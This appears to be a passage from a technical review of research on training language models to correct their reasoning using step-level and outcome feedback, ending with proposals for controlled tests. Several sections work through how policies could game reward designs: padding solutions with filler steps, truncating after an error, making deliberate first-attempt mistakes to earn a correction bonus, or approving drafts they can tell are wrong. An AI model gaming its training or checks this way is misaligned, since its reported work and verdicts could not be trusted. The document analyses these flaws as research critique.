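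Other differences between the methods could account for some of the gain. The reward stage ran for 60 passes over the data, while the fine-tuning baseline had three. The feedback-trained policies also had help from GPT-4o, which could see the true solution, and the baselines had no equivalent. No experiment isolates the effect of giving the error location. The study describes one table as an ablation of the feedback types, but the table only subtracts the method's error shares from those of the baselines. An ablation would require removing one type of feedback and training again. Training with the same explanations but no step numbers could isolate the effect of location, provided the explanations didn't reveal the step in some other way.

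### How a policy could exploit the reward

The position-based reward has weaknesses that follow from its formula. Jaiswal and colleagues don't report that their policies exploited them. Suppose a revision makes its first error at step 3 of 5:

| Revision | First error | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | step 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Four correct filler steps added at the start | step 7 | 9 | 0.70 |
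| Everything after the error deleted | step 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Error corrected | none | 5 | 1.00 |

A correct revision still gets the highest reward, but a policy that can't correct the error can raise its reward by restating the question in four harmless steps, or by stopping as soon as it makes an error. Enough filler brings the reward arbitrarily close to 1. Comparing the number of steps before and after training would show whether this happened.

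The reward also can't go below zero, so training pushes up the probability of every sampled revision, even one that is worse than the draft. If the draft scores 0.50 and the revision scores 0.33 because its first error is at step 2 of 5, the update still makes the revision more probable. The draft's log-probability is a constant in the calculation and drops out of the gradient, although Jaiswal and colleagues describe the objective as encouraging improvement over the draft. Using *r*₂ − *r*₁ as the reward would give −0.17 in this example and discourage the revision.

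Over many samples, training still favours better revisions, because they get larger updates and gain probability at the expense of worse ones. But the method samples only one revision per draft at each update, with no others to compare it with, so the updates will be noisy. If the policy never produces a good revision of some draft, training can only reinforce poor ones.

Another problem is that the published code counts steps by looking for headings such as "Step 1:", but the sample training solutions use XML tags. When the code finds no headings, it sets *n* to 1. An error at step 3 would then earn 3/2, or 1.5, which is more than a correct solution earns. According to the limitations section, unusual formatting would corrupt the reward without anyone noticing. If the policies wrote in the tagged format and the training runs used this code, the rewards were often wrong.

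### Training the critic instead

Better feedback can also improve revisions without any change to the editor. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025) shows this with a method called CTRL, which trains a separate critic and keeps the model that writes and revises code fixed. The critic samples several critiques of each program, whether faulty or correct, and the fixed model revises the program using each one. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

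The critique covers the whole program, with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, so CTRL doesn't test step scores. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the fixed model solved 7.88% at the first attempt. The changes after one revision, as shares of all problems, were:

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, untrained as a critic | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
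| After imitation training | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning (CTRL) | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Although the editor had not been trained, it repaired 5.1% of wrong programs, up from 2.5%, and broke 11% of correct ones, down from 23%. The same critic also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.61% to 23.03%, even though GPT-4o had not been used in the critic's training.

The wording of the critic's feedback also matters. The fixed model reached 8.97% when it revised using raw test results, and 11.76%, the same as with CTRL, when it first wrote a critique based on those results. A policy may therefore fail to use a correct verdict because it isn't told what to change.

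*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also trains only the critic, using preferences between the revised answers. Its limitations section leaves to future work training the revising model to make better use of critiques.

A gain after feedback is evidence of a better editor only if the feedback stays the same. The cleanest test would give the trained and untrained editors the same drafts and comments. *REFINER* makes part of this comparison by switching the critic on and off, which shows how much the trained model uses it. Its critic also raised GPT-3.5's share of correct equations from 64.1% to 67.3% without further training, so some of the benefit comes from the comments alone.

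### How much the location helps

*GLoRe* comes closest to isolating the effect of the error's location. The same editor revised the same wrong drafts, with either the ORM or the SORM marking the error. The editor fixed more drafts with the SORM's markers in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points. The two models must often have marked the same step, so moving the marker to a better step probably has a larger effect than these differences show.

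However, global edits, which were given no location, repaired nearly as many drafts on GSM8K and slightly more on SVAMP. One reason is that the SORM's locations were often wrong. Another is that a location restricts the editor as well as guiding it, because a local edit must keep everything before the marker. If the correct steps lead to a division that the editor usually gets wrong, a local edit has to attempt it again, while a global edit can use another method.

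Havrilla and colleagues also trained an editor with the marker placed after the step from which the policy was most likely to succeed, even if the next step was correct. This editor repaired 14% of wrong drafts, while the editor with SORM locations repaired 21%. Marking the likely error worked better, but the two editors had different training data and the estimates of success were noisy.

On this evidence, a trained editor can use step-level feedback, but the error's location alone seems to add only a few points on grade-school problems. *REFINER* found a larger effect, but its comments gave both the location and the type of error. The physics study doesn't separate the effects of location and error type either, and much of the rise from 53% to 65% in *GLoRe* came from trying two edits and having the ORM choose among the results. Testing *GLoRe*'s editor with the marker on a random step,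 as a control, would give a firmer estimate of how much the location helps.

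## Can a policy learn to edit when the verifier is no longer there?

The editors in *GLoRe* and *REFINER* work best when a second model marks or describes the error for them each time. Another option is to use feedback only during training, so that the policy later does better on its own. After such training, a policy might do any of three things, each of which needs its own test: write a better first draft of the coat problem, retract the tax step while still writing, or revise the finished 68 draft without a verdict.

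### Fine-tuning on a corrected step

Intervention training (InT), which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, aims at better first drafts. It takes problems that the policy keeps failing and turns failed rollouts into training examples:

1. The policy compares its rollout with a reference solution and picks out the first wrong step.
2. It writes a replacement for that step, usually under 200 tokens long. A full rollout averages nearly 7,000.
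3. The researchers discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
4. The policy continues 32 times from the replacement, and the example stays in the training set only if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the policy to write the sound steps followed by the replacement.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers follows.

To test the replacements themselves, the team took 334 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 tries. They then counted how many it could solve from different starting points:

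| Where the new attempt starts | Problems solved, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| From the problem alone | 40 |
| After the last sound step | 31 |
| After the wrong step | 29 |
| After the policy's replacement, written without the reference | 47 |
| After the policy's replacement, written with the reference | 80 |
| After a larger model's replacement, written with the reference | 101 |

Restarting after the last sound step did no better than starting from scratch, so removing the error wasn't enough. The policy also needed a better replacement step, and it wrote much better ones when it could see the reference solution. Some of that improvement probably came from ideas in the reference, since a replacement can include a key idea without giving the answer. Without the reference, the policy also had to find the error by itself, so the drop from 80 to 47 could come from locating errors less accurately,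 writing worse replacements, or both.

Yang and colleagues also report that 0.07% of continuations from the wrong step succeeded, compared with 1.56% from the replacement the policy wrote with the reference. The lower figure doesn't fit the stated 32 continuations per problem, because solving 29 of the 334 problems once each would already give 0.27%, but it would fit 128. If the weaker methods did get more tries than the replacements, the table understates the benefit of a good replacement.

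The fine-tuned policy's performance depended heavily on its training text. On a separate set of 235 problems, it solved 202 after training on the sound steps and the replacement, 162 when the text left out the sound steps, and 111 when the text continued to the end of the corrected solution. Yang and colleagues suspect that imitating complete solutions narrows the range of solutions the policy later explores.

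The next table shows results after reinforcement learning. The last column is the average score across the four test sets. On two of them, a problem counts as solved if any of eight tries succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
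| Imitating rewrites of whole failed solutions, then reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

InT scored highest in both columns, but most of the improvement came from outcome-only training. On IMO-AnswerBench, reinforcement learning alone produced about 12 of the 14 points gained. The remaining 2 points are uncertain because the test used only 40 of the benchmark's problems. InT leads plain reinforcement learning by 5.5 points in the average Yang and colleagues published, but by 3.0 points when the training problems are excluded.

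InT's fine-tuning signal is step-level because it depends on locating one wrong step and replacing it. Rewriting whole solutions did worse, but this doesn't establish that step-level correction is better, because those rewrites also taught the policy to imitate complete solutions, which hurt InT too. The team did not compare InT with a PRM because no high-quality PRM existed for the Qwen3 models and training one would have been expensive.

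The training text contains no visible edits. After fine-tuning, the policy gave replacement steps a higher probability on unseen problems as well, so it had learned to avoid some errors. These results don't show whether it also got better at retracting a step or revising a draft.

### Turning critiques into better first drafts

InT needs a reference solution for every problem. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written critiques instead. During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers a problem, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model criticises the answer, and the policy tries again. At test time, the policy gets one attempt and no critique.

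The obvious way to train on these exchanges is to run GRPO on the combined reward of both attempts. Suppose the critique of the coat draft is that the tax applies to the reduced price, and the second attempt reaches 66. The update makes that second attempt more likely given the problem, the first draft and the critique. A new problem comes with no critique, so the policy can keep writing "10% of 80" in its first drafts.

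Song and colleagues report that this training improved second attempts but brought little gain on first attempts. That needs some qualification. The table shows the accuracy of first attempts, with no critique, after each kind of training:

| Test | Untrained | One-attempt GRPO | Two-attempt GRPO | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
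| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The top three rows are reasoning puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, for example, the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. Two-attempt training improved first attempts on most tests, but usually no more than training without critiques did. Binary Matrix is a clear exception. The untrained policy solved it about once in a thousand tries, so the critiques may have produced the first successes that training could reinforce.

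The method called self-distillation trains the policy to write the revised answer without having seen the critique. With *y*₂ for the second attempt, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(y_2) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\big]$$

The policy generated *y*₂ with its draft and the critique in context, but the update raises or lowers the probability of *y*₂ given only the problem *x*. The baseline *b* is the average reward of the first attempts.

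This choice of baseline matters. Suppose one of four first drafts of the coat problem is right, and all four revisions are right. If the baseline is the average revision, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy learns nothing exactly when the critiques are working perfectly. If the baseline is the average first draft, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Strictly, the update should also correct for the policy having written *y*₂ from a different prompt. This correction is a product of one ratio per token, which can become extremely large or small in a long solution. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results by leaving the correction out, although this biases the update.

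Their other method also trains the policy to predict the critique *c* from the problem *x* and the draft *y*₁, by adding the loss −log π(*c* | *x*, *y*₁). The policy learns to write comments such as "the tax applies to the reduced price". At test time it can criticise and revise its own draft without another model. When the team allowed up to five rounds, accuracy on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 rose for a few rounds and then levelled off. The method can therefore improve revision as well as first drafts.

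The signal was only partly step-level. A critique can point to a particular step, but it covers a whole attempt, and nobody labels the steps. Self-distillation did worse when the critiques were replaced with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was right, so the content of the critiques helped. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of locating the error from the effect of explaining it.

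Outcome-only training did far worse on the puzzles and only slightly worse on MATH500. However, the critiques came from a model about thirty times the policy's size, which outcome-only training didn't use. To see how much of the gain depends on criticism, the team could also train the small policy on the large model's own solutions.

### Learning to retract from marked mistakes

Ye and colleagues gave their models direct practice in retracting mistakes. They trained small language models from scratch on synthetic word problems with easy arithmetic. The usual mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before finding the values it depends on.

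Their program inserts such mistakes into correct solutions. At the start of each sentence, it has a set probability of naming a quantity that the solver can't calculate yet and then adding a marker that withdraws it. A solution to the coat problem might begin with "the final price is", followed by the marker and then the calculation of the discount.

Training on solutions with mistakes inserted at a probability of 0.5 raised accuracy on the hardest medium-length problems from 78% to about 94%. These models were trained on the same number of tokens as those trained on error-free solutions, and therefore on fewer problems. The method described earlier, resampling a sentence whenever a probe detected an error, raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

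Even when mistakes were inserted into the training text with probability 0.2, the trained models withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. They usually write correct steps because the next step in the training text is still correct four-fifths of the time. Excluding the mistakes from the training loss made little difference.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from retraction. A model that retracts a step on one problem in four could correct a lot of errors, but it may also have learned to plan better and make fewer errors to begin with. Disabling the marker at test time could help separate the two effects.

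The timing of the training also mattered. Ye and colleagues took models already trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on the marked mistakes using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This didn't significantly improve accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights did, but it needed about as much data as the original training. Learning to detect errors, by contrast, needed only a tiny change to the model. If this also holds for ordinary language models, brief fine-tuning could teach a policy to recognise its errors without teaching it to correct them.

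The program tracked the location of every mistake, so the step-level signal was exact. The policy learned by imitation and was compared with one trained on error-free solutions, so the study doesn't test whether outcome rewards would have done as well. Exact labels may not be essential. Inserting a later step from the same solution as a fake mistake worked almost as well, even though some of those steps weren't errors, and this makes such data easier to prepare from ordinary solutions.

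### Self-correction under outcome rewards

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known evidence that a model can learn to retract steps without having its mistakes marked. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. During training, R1-Zero began to stop, question earlier steps and try another approach. DeepSeek had decided against using PRMs, so this behaviour didn't depend on step-level rewards.

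Outcome rewards can reinforce retraction because they credit the whole rollout. If a policy writes "tax is 10% of 80", retracts it and reaches the correct answer, 66, the retraction gets the same positive credit as everything else in the rollout, including the bad step and any pointless checking.

Later work suggests that much of this checking doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, examined solutions to MATH500 by Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on R1's output. More than 90% of revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong, and only a small fraction corrected a wrong answer.

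Han and colleagues tracked only the answers that a model proposed to the whole problem, so they would miss a model that corrected the tax step before it stated a price. Their count also includes cases where the model restated a right answer, which must be common on a test that these models find fairly easy. The 90% figure therefore shows that a lot of the checking was redundant, but it is weak evidence of how often a model corrects its errors. The four models also did not include R1 itself.

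### Why imitation failed to teach revision

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied how a policy revises its work without being told whether it is correct. They had the policy solve a problem, then told it that there might be an error in its solution. The message was the same for correct and incorrect solutions, so the policy had to decide for itself whether to change anything.

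They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own revisions. One version learned only from exchanges in which a wrong draft became right, and another from wrong drafts paired with separately sampled correct solutions. The table compares these with reinforcement learning on a single attempt and with SCoRe, the team's own method. The last two columns show shares of all MATH problems in the test.

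| Training | First draft right | Revision right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Imitating wrong–right and right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
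| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed because the corrections in the training data applied to the old policy's mistakes, and training changed which mistakes the policy made. As fine-tuning went on, the policy got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones. With code, too, training on pairs raised the policy's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its revisions of its own programs lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

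With right–right pairs in the training data, the policy also learned to leave its drafts alone. Its revisions didn't spoil any right answers, but they didn't fix any wrong ones either, so it hadn't learned to edit.

Reinforcement learning on second attempts had a similar problem. A policy can earn full reward on the training problems either by revising well or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. Standard training pushed the policy towards repetition. Both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second didn't grow.

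### How SCoRe keeps the policy revising

SCoRe discourages repetition in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the policy for moving its first attempts away from the starting model's. The first attempts therefore keep their mistakes, and the policy can earn more reward only by learning to correct them.

In the second stage, SCoRe rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

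$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the outcome rewards of the draft and the revision. With α = 2, fixing a wrong draft earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right one costs 2. Adding up the rewards for both attempts gives:

| Draft | Revision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 66 | 3 |
| 66 | 66 | 2 |
| 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 66 | 68 | −1 |

When α is above 1, the range Kumar and colleagues recommend, the total reward is higher for getting the answer wrong and then fixing it than for getting it right both times. If the first attempt shares the credit for the bonus, a policy could increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

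On mathematics, a policy trained with SCoRe mainly learned when to leave its work alone. The accuracy of its revisions on MATH rose from 41.4% to 64.4%. Of that 23.0-point gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right drafts, 7.4 from better first drafts, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong drafts. The harm rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the repair rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

The coding results are better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, SCoRe barely changed the first-draft accuracy of another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro (53.7% before, 52.4% after). The repair rate rose from about 17% to 32%, and accuracy after revision rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

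SCoRe used no step-level signal, only a check of each finished attempt. Outcome rewards can therefore teach revision, provided the training compares the draft with the revision. Training on single attempts gave the best first drafts in the table, at 61.8% accuracy, but revising them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. This is clear evidence that a policy can get better at solving problems without learning to edit.

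Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh sampling, allowing each method 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over fresh attempts gained 7.4 points, while writing 16 attempts and revising each one once gained 10.5. The extra gain therefore doesn't come only from having more tries.

### Separate rewards for attempts and checks

SCoRe always has the policy revise exactly once. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the policy decide when to stop. It writes a solution, checks it, and either finishes if it judges the solution correct or tries again if not. The policy first learns this pattern by imitating examples that use its own wrong attempts, and reinforcement learning then improves it.

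The experiments used two kinds of reward. The outcome-level reward applies to the whole sequence and is 1 if the last solution is right and −1 otherwise. The process-level reward scores each attempt and each check separately, giving 1 for a right answer or a correct verdict and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the policy answers 68, judges that wrong, then answers 66 and judges that right. The outcome-level reward gives 1 to the whole sequence, including the first attempt. The process-level reward gives −1 to the first attempt and 1 to each of the other three parts.

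To turn these rewards into advantages, Ma and colleagues compare each part with others that follow the same history of rewards. For instance, they compare the second attempt at the coat problem with other attempts after one failure and one correct check. Otherwise, a check that follows an easy success could get a better baseline than one that follows a difficult failure.

Neither type of reward was clearly better. Process-level rewards were especially good at improving the intermediate attempts and checks, which Ma and colleagues think may help weaker models. Outcome-level rewards consistently improved more capable models, which the researchers attribute to greater freedom to explore. The process-level rewards scored whole attempts and whole checks, so the comparison doesn't test whether marking the tax step would help.

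The abstract of *S2R* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 with only 3,100 examples of self-checking and correction. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on another 10,000 problems. A simpler approach, training the same model to imitate a similar number of long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 80.2%, or 1.4 points less.

### Penalising unnecessary revisions

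The structured reasoning method of Han and colleagues, from January 2026, also trains checking and revision separately. The policy writes an answer, then a critique that ends in a verdict. It must revise the answer if the verdict is "incorrect" and stop if it is "correct". An initial round of imitation training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts on mathematical problems from 56% to 72%. The first stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and right verdicts, then raised it to 87%.

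The second stage rewards the final answer and adds an adjustment for the revision. Han and colleagues describe this as rewarding successful corrections, but with their settings every adjustment for a revision is negative. Leaving aside the small reward for correct formatting, the totals are:

| Draft | What the policy does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | stops | 1.0 |
| Right | revises, still right | 0.5 |
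| Right | revises, now wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | stops | 0 |
| Wrong | revises, still wrong | −0.3 |
| Wrong | revises, now right | 0.9 |

This discourages needless changes, but it could also discourage accurate verdicts. If a policy fixes a wrong draft with probability *q*, revising earns 0.9*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.25. On harder problems, where *q* falls below that, the policy earns more by stopping, but the format allows it to stop only after calling the draft correct. The second stage has no separate reward for a correct verdict, so training could teach the policy to approve drafts that it can recognise as wrong. The reported verdict accuracies were all measured before the second stage, so they can't show whether this happened.

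The full method did slightly better than outcome-only training. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.0%, compared with 46.7% for the better of two models trained by GRPO on final answers. The other two models gained 0.7 and 0.8 points. The method also shortened solutions, by nearly half for the smaller Qwen model on MATH500. As in *S2R*, the rewards apply to whole drafts and revisions, not to individual steps. The average scores don't show how much of the gain came from revision, because the training also improved first answers and verdicts.

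### Proofs, where there is no answer to check

An answer key can't show whether a proof is sound, so DeepSeek trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 to list the flaws in a proof and grade it. It also trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether those flaws were real.

The proof-writing model, or generator, then learned to assess each proof after writing it. Its reward depended on both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment, so claiming that a flawed proof was complete lowered its reward. After training, the generator could use its own assessments to refine a proof over several rounds.

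The assessments can refer to particular steps, but the grades apply to whole proofs, so this isn't a test of step-level rewards either. There is also no simple answer check to serve as the outcome-only alternative. The generator's independence at test time depends on a good deal of outside judgment during training. Yang and colleagues point out that training a meta-verifier requires supervision from people or a larger model.

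## How can one test whether a policy has learned to edit from step-level feedback?

A direct test would give a policy the same faulty drafts several times, changing only the feedback. Most training studies instead report accuracy on new problems, which can rise just because the policy writes better first drafts.

Suppose researchers have a starting policy, a copy of it trained with step-level feedback, and a large set of the starting policy's drafts. People have marked the first error in every wrong draft. Both policies then revise each draft under six conditions, with all the messages padded to the same length. The repair rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

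| Feedback on the coat draft | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 20% | 30% |
| Neutral text: "Read the problem again and check your work" | 22% | 32% |
| Verdict: "This solution is wrong" | 28% | 38% |
| True location: "Step 3 is wrong" | 31% | 48% |
| False location: "Step 2 is wrong" | 26% | 30% |
| True location and reason: "Step 3 is wrong because the tax applies to the reduced price" | 45% | 62% |

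Giving the policy neutral text instead of feedback shows how much it gains from extra prompting alone. This control is needed because even the word "Wait" prompts many corrections. Subtracting this gain from the gain with a verdict gives the value of knowing that the draft is wrong.

A location also reveals that an error exists, and Havrilla and colleagues suspected that their error marker helped partly for this reason. The value of the location itself is therefore the repair rate with the true location minus the rate with only the verdict. In the table, this difference is 3 points for the starting policy and 10 for the trained one, so training added 7 points to what the policy gains from a location. The trained policy's repair rate with no feedback is also 10 points higher, but that could come from better problem-solving.

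The false location tests whether the policy follows the flagged step. If true and false locations gave the same repair rate, the policy would be ignoring the step number. Training widens the gap between them from 5 points to 18, but the trained policy does worse with a false location than with a bare verdict, so it has also become easier to mislead. Including the reason adds 14 points for both policies, so training didn't improve how the policy uses explanations.

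Correct drafts contain no error to locate, but a tester can still run the policy on them with no feedback, neutral text, a correct verdict or a false alarm. The false alarms show how easily the policy introduces errors into correct work.

Researchers should repeat the test on drafts that each policy writes itself. In the SCoRe study, imitation training made a policy better at correcting old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones. A stronger policy's remaining errors may be harder to fix, so its overall repair rate on its own drafts isn't directly comparable with the starting policy's, but the differences in repair rate between feedback conditions are still useful.

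### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

A policy may treat a draft differently depending on who seems to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* measures this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer opens the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

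$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and 448 solutions from PRM800K in which a language model had made errors. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that they recovered from an error in their own reply only about a third as often as from the same error in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was smaller but still large, at 41.4%.

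The version with the error in the model's reply tests retraction, because the model has to withdraw text it is already continuing. The other version is closer to revision. Neither version includes feedback, and the grader checks only the final answer, so a model could succeed by ignoring the planted text and solving the problem from scratch.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. When models received mistakes they had left uncorrected, now in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, so these figures are a lower bound on the share of errors they could have corrected but didn't. A test of editing should include natural errors, because those are what an editor has to fix in practice.

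The training data is the likely cause of the blind spot. In several common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were mostly mathematical, but over 98% of the training examples were not, so the improvement carried over from other fields.

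This training used LoRA, which had not significantly helped the small models that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch. Llama's ordinary training text probably contained many corrections, which could explain the difference. Like R1-Zero, Llama learned this without step labels.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink if the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. A training study should therefore report accuracy on both the user's errors and the model's own. After fine-tuning, Llama reached the right answer on 55.6% of the grade-school problems when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in its own reply.

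A further experiment directly changed the internal states of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average difference between a model's states in the two versions gave a direction that represents whose turn it is. Shifting the states towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally had little effect. The six feedback conditions should therefore present the draft in the same role, or a change of role could look like an effect of the feedback.

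### Controls for the training and the extra computation

The computation used for revision could instead produce more attempts. If a draft and its revision take 500 tokens each and the verifier uses 1,000, the control should use 2,000 tokens for fresh attempts and choose among them by majority vote or with the same verifier. Fresh attempts can be hard to beat, as Yang and colleagues found with their restarts.

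The experiment also needs a policy trained only on outcomes, with the same starting weights, problems, number of rollouts and number of updates. If this policy gains as much from being told the true location of an error as the policy trained with step-level feedback does, the step-level training wasn't necessary for that skill.

At test time, some of the flags should come from a verifier that was not used in training. A policy trained on GPT-4o's comments might learn to respond to GPT-4o's phrasing, or to fix only the kinds of error that GPT-4o tends to flag. Testing a policy trained on mathematics in another domain, such as code or chemistry, would show whether it had learned a general way to use feedback.

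*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi and colleagues, sets out further criteria for a fair test:

- The first drafts should be the best that the available prompts, tools and training can produce. In Self-Refine, an early self-correction method, some prompts for the first answers contained examples with wrong labels, which left more for revision to fix.
- The system shouldn't use the answer key. RCI Prompting, another early method, used the key to leave right answers alone, which hid any harm that revision would have done.
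- A claim that revision beats other methods requires a comparison with strong alternatives at a similar computing cost.
- Researchers should measure the quality of the feedback as well as the final answers.

The condition with the true error location breaks the rule about the answer key, since nobody using the system would know where the error is. It still tests whether the policy can use correct feedback. Testing whether the whole system works requires flags from a real verifier.

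Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was producing reliable feedback. *Feedback Friction* later found that models also leave errors uncorrected after good feedback, so the test needs to measure both the quality of the feedback and whether the policy corrects its errors when the feedback is good.

### Why a right answer isn't enough

Final accuracy doesn't separate the wrong drafts an editor repairs from the right ones it spoils, so two different editors can get the same score. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are right. One editor repairs six wrong drafts and spoils four right ones, while another repairs two and spoils none. Both finish at 82%, but the first should leave more right drafts alone and the second should fix more wrong ones. Final accuracy alone wouldn't show that most of SCoRe's improvement on mathematics came from spoiling fewer right drafts.

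A test that skips correct drafts can't measure how often a policy's edits make them wrong. In their text-feedback study, Song and colleagues ended an exchange by default if the first answer was correct, so the policy had no chance to introduce an error.

Even a separate count of repairs can mislead if the grader checks only the answer. An editor could leave "tax is 10% of 80, which is 8" in the coat draft and change only the last line to "the price is 66". The answer would be right, but the faulty step would still be there. Another editor might correct the tax to 6 but forget to update the total. It would get no credit, although it fixed the step that the verifier flagged. A third might discard the draft and write 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 66, which is a good solution but little evidence that it can edit.

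The grader should check whether the edit corrected the faulty step, whether the later steps follow from the correction, and whether the edit kept the earlier sound steps. People should check a sample of these judgments, especially if a language model does the grading.

### How many drafts the test needs

Suppose the true repair rate is 40% with a verdict and 45% with a location. For two separate groups of drafts, the usual formula gives the number of wrong drafts in each condition as

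$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.60\,\big]}{(0.45 - 0.40)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). A policy that gets 80% of its first drafts right would have to attempt about 7,650 problems to produce that many wrong first drafts.

Using the same drafts in both conditions can reduce the number of drafts needed. If the two conditions give different results on only 20% of the drafts, about 630 are enough. But the main question is whether training increased the benefit of being told an error's location, which involves four repair rates instead of two. With separate groups, detecting a 5-point increase in that benefit takes roughly twice as many drafts per condition as detecting a 5-point difference between two repair rates. Measuring harm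 requires a separate sample of about 1,140 correct drafts per condition to distinguish a harm rate of 4% from 2%.

Many published differences are too small for the tests that produced them to detect reliably. In *GLoRe*, better error locations raised the larger model's repair rate on GSM8K from 26.2% to 28.3%. If each method were tested on a separate set of drafts, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 7,000 wrong drafts for each method, several times the number of problems in the whole test set. Testing more drafts also wouldn't show how much the result depends on a lucky training run, so each method needs to be trained several times.

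### What the main studies have tested

None of the studies below combines all these controls. *REFINER* came closest to varying the feedback, testing the model with no critic, a learned critic, a perfect critic and a partly random one. It never tested a bare verdict, so its results can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of knowing that the equation was wrong. SCoRe reports the clearest counts of repairs and harms, but it uses no step-level feedback. In the table, "unclear" marks points that have not been established.

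| Study | Feedback varied on the same drafts | Fresh attempts, equal budget | Outcome-only training, same data | Verifier not used in training | Another domain | Repairs and harms counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues (*REFINER*) | partly | unclear | no, only imitation without a critic | partly, a learned critic at test | unclear | unclear |
| Havrilla and colleagues (*GLoRe*) | partly, two sources of location or none | partly, equal number of candidates | no | partly, locations from the ORM | no | repairs only |
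| Jaiswal and colleagues (physics) | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Yang and colleagues (InT) | no, only restart points before training | unclear, numbers of tries may differ | yes | no | no | no |
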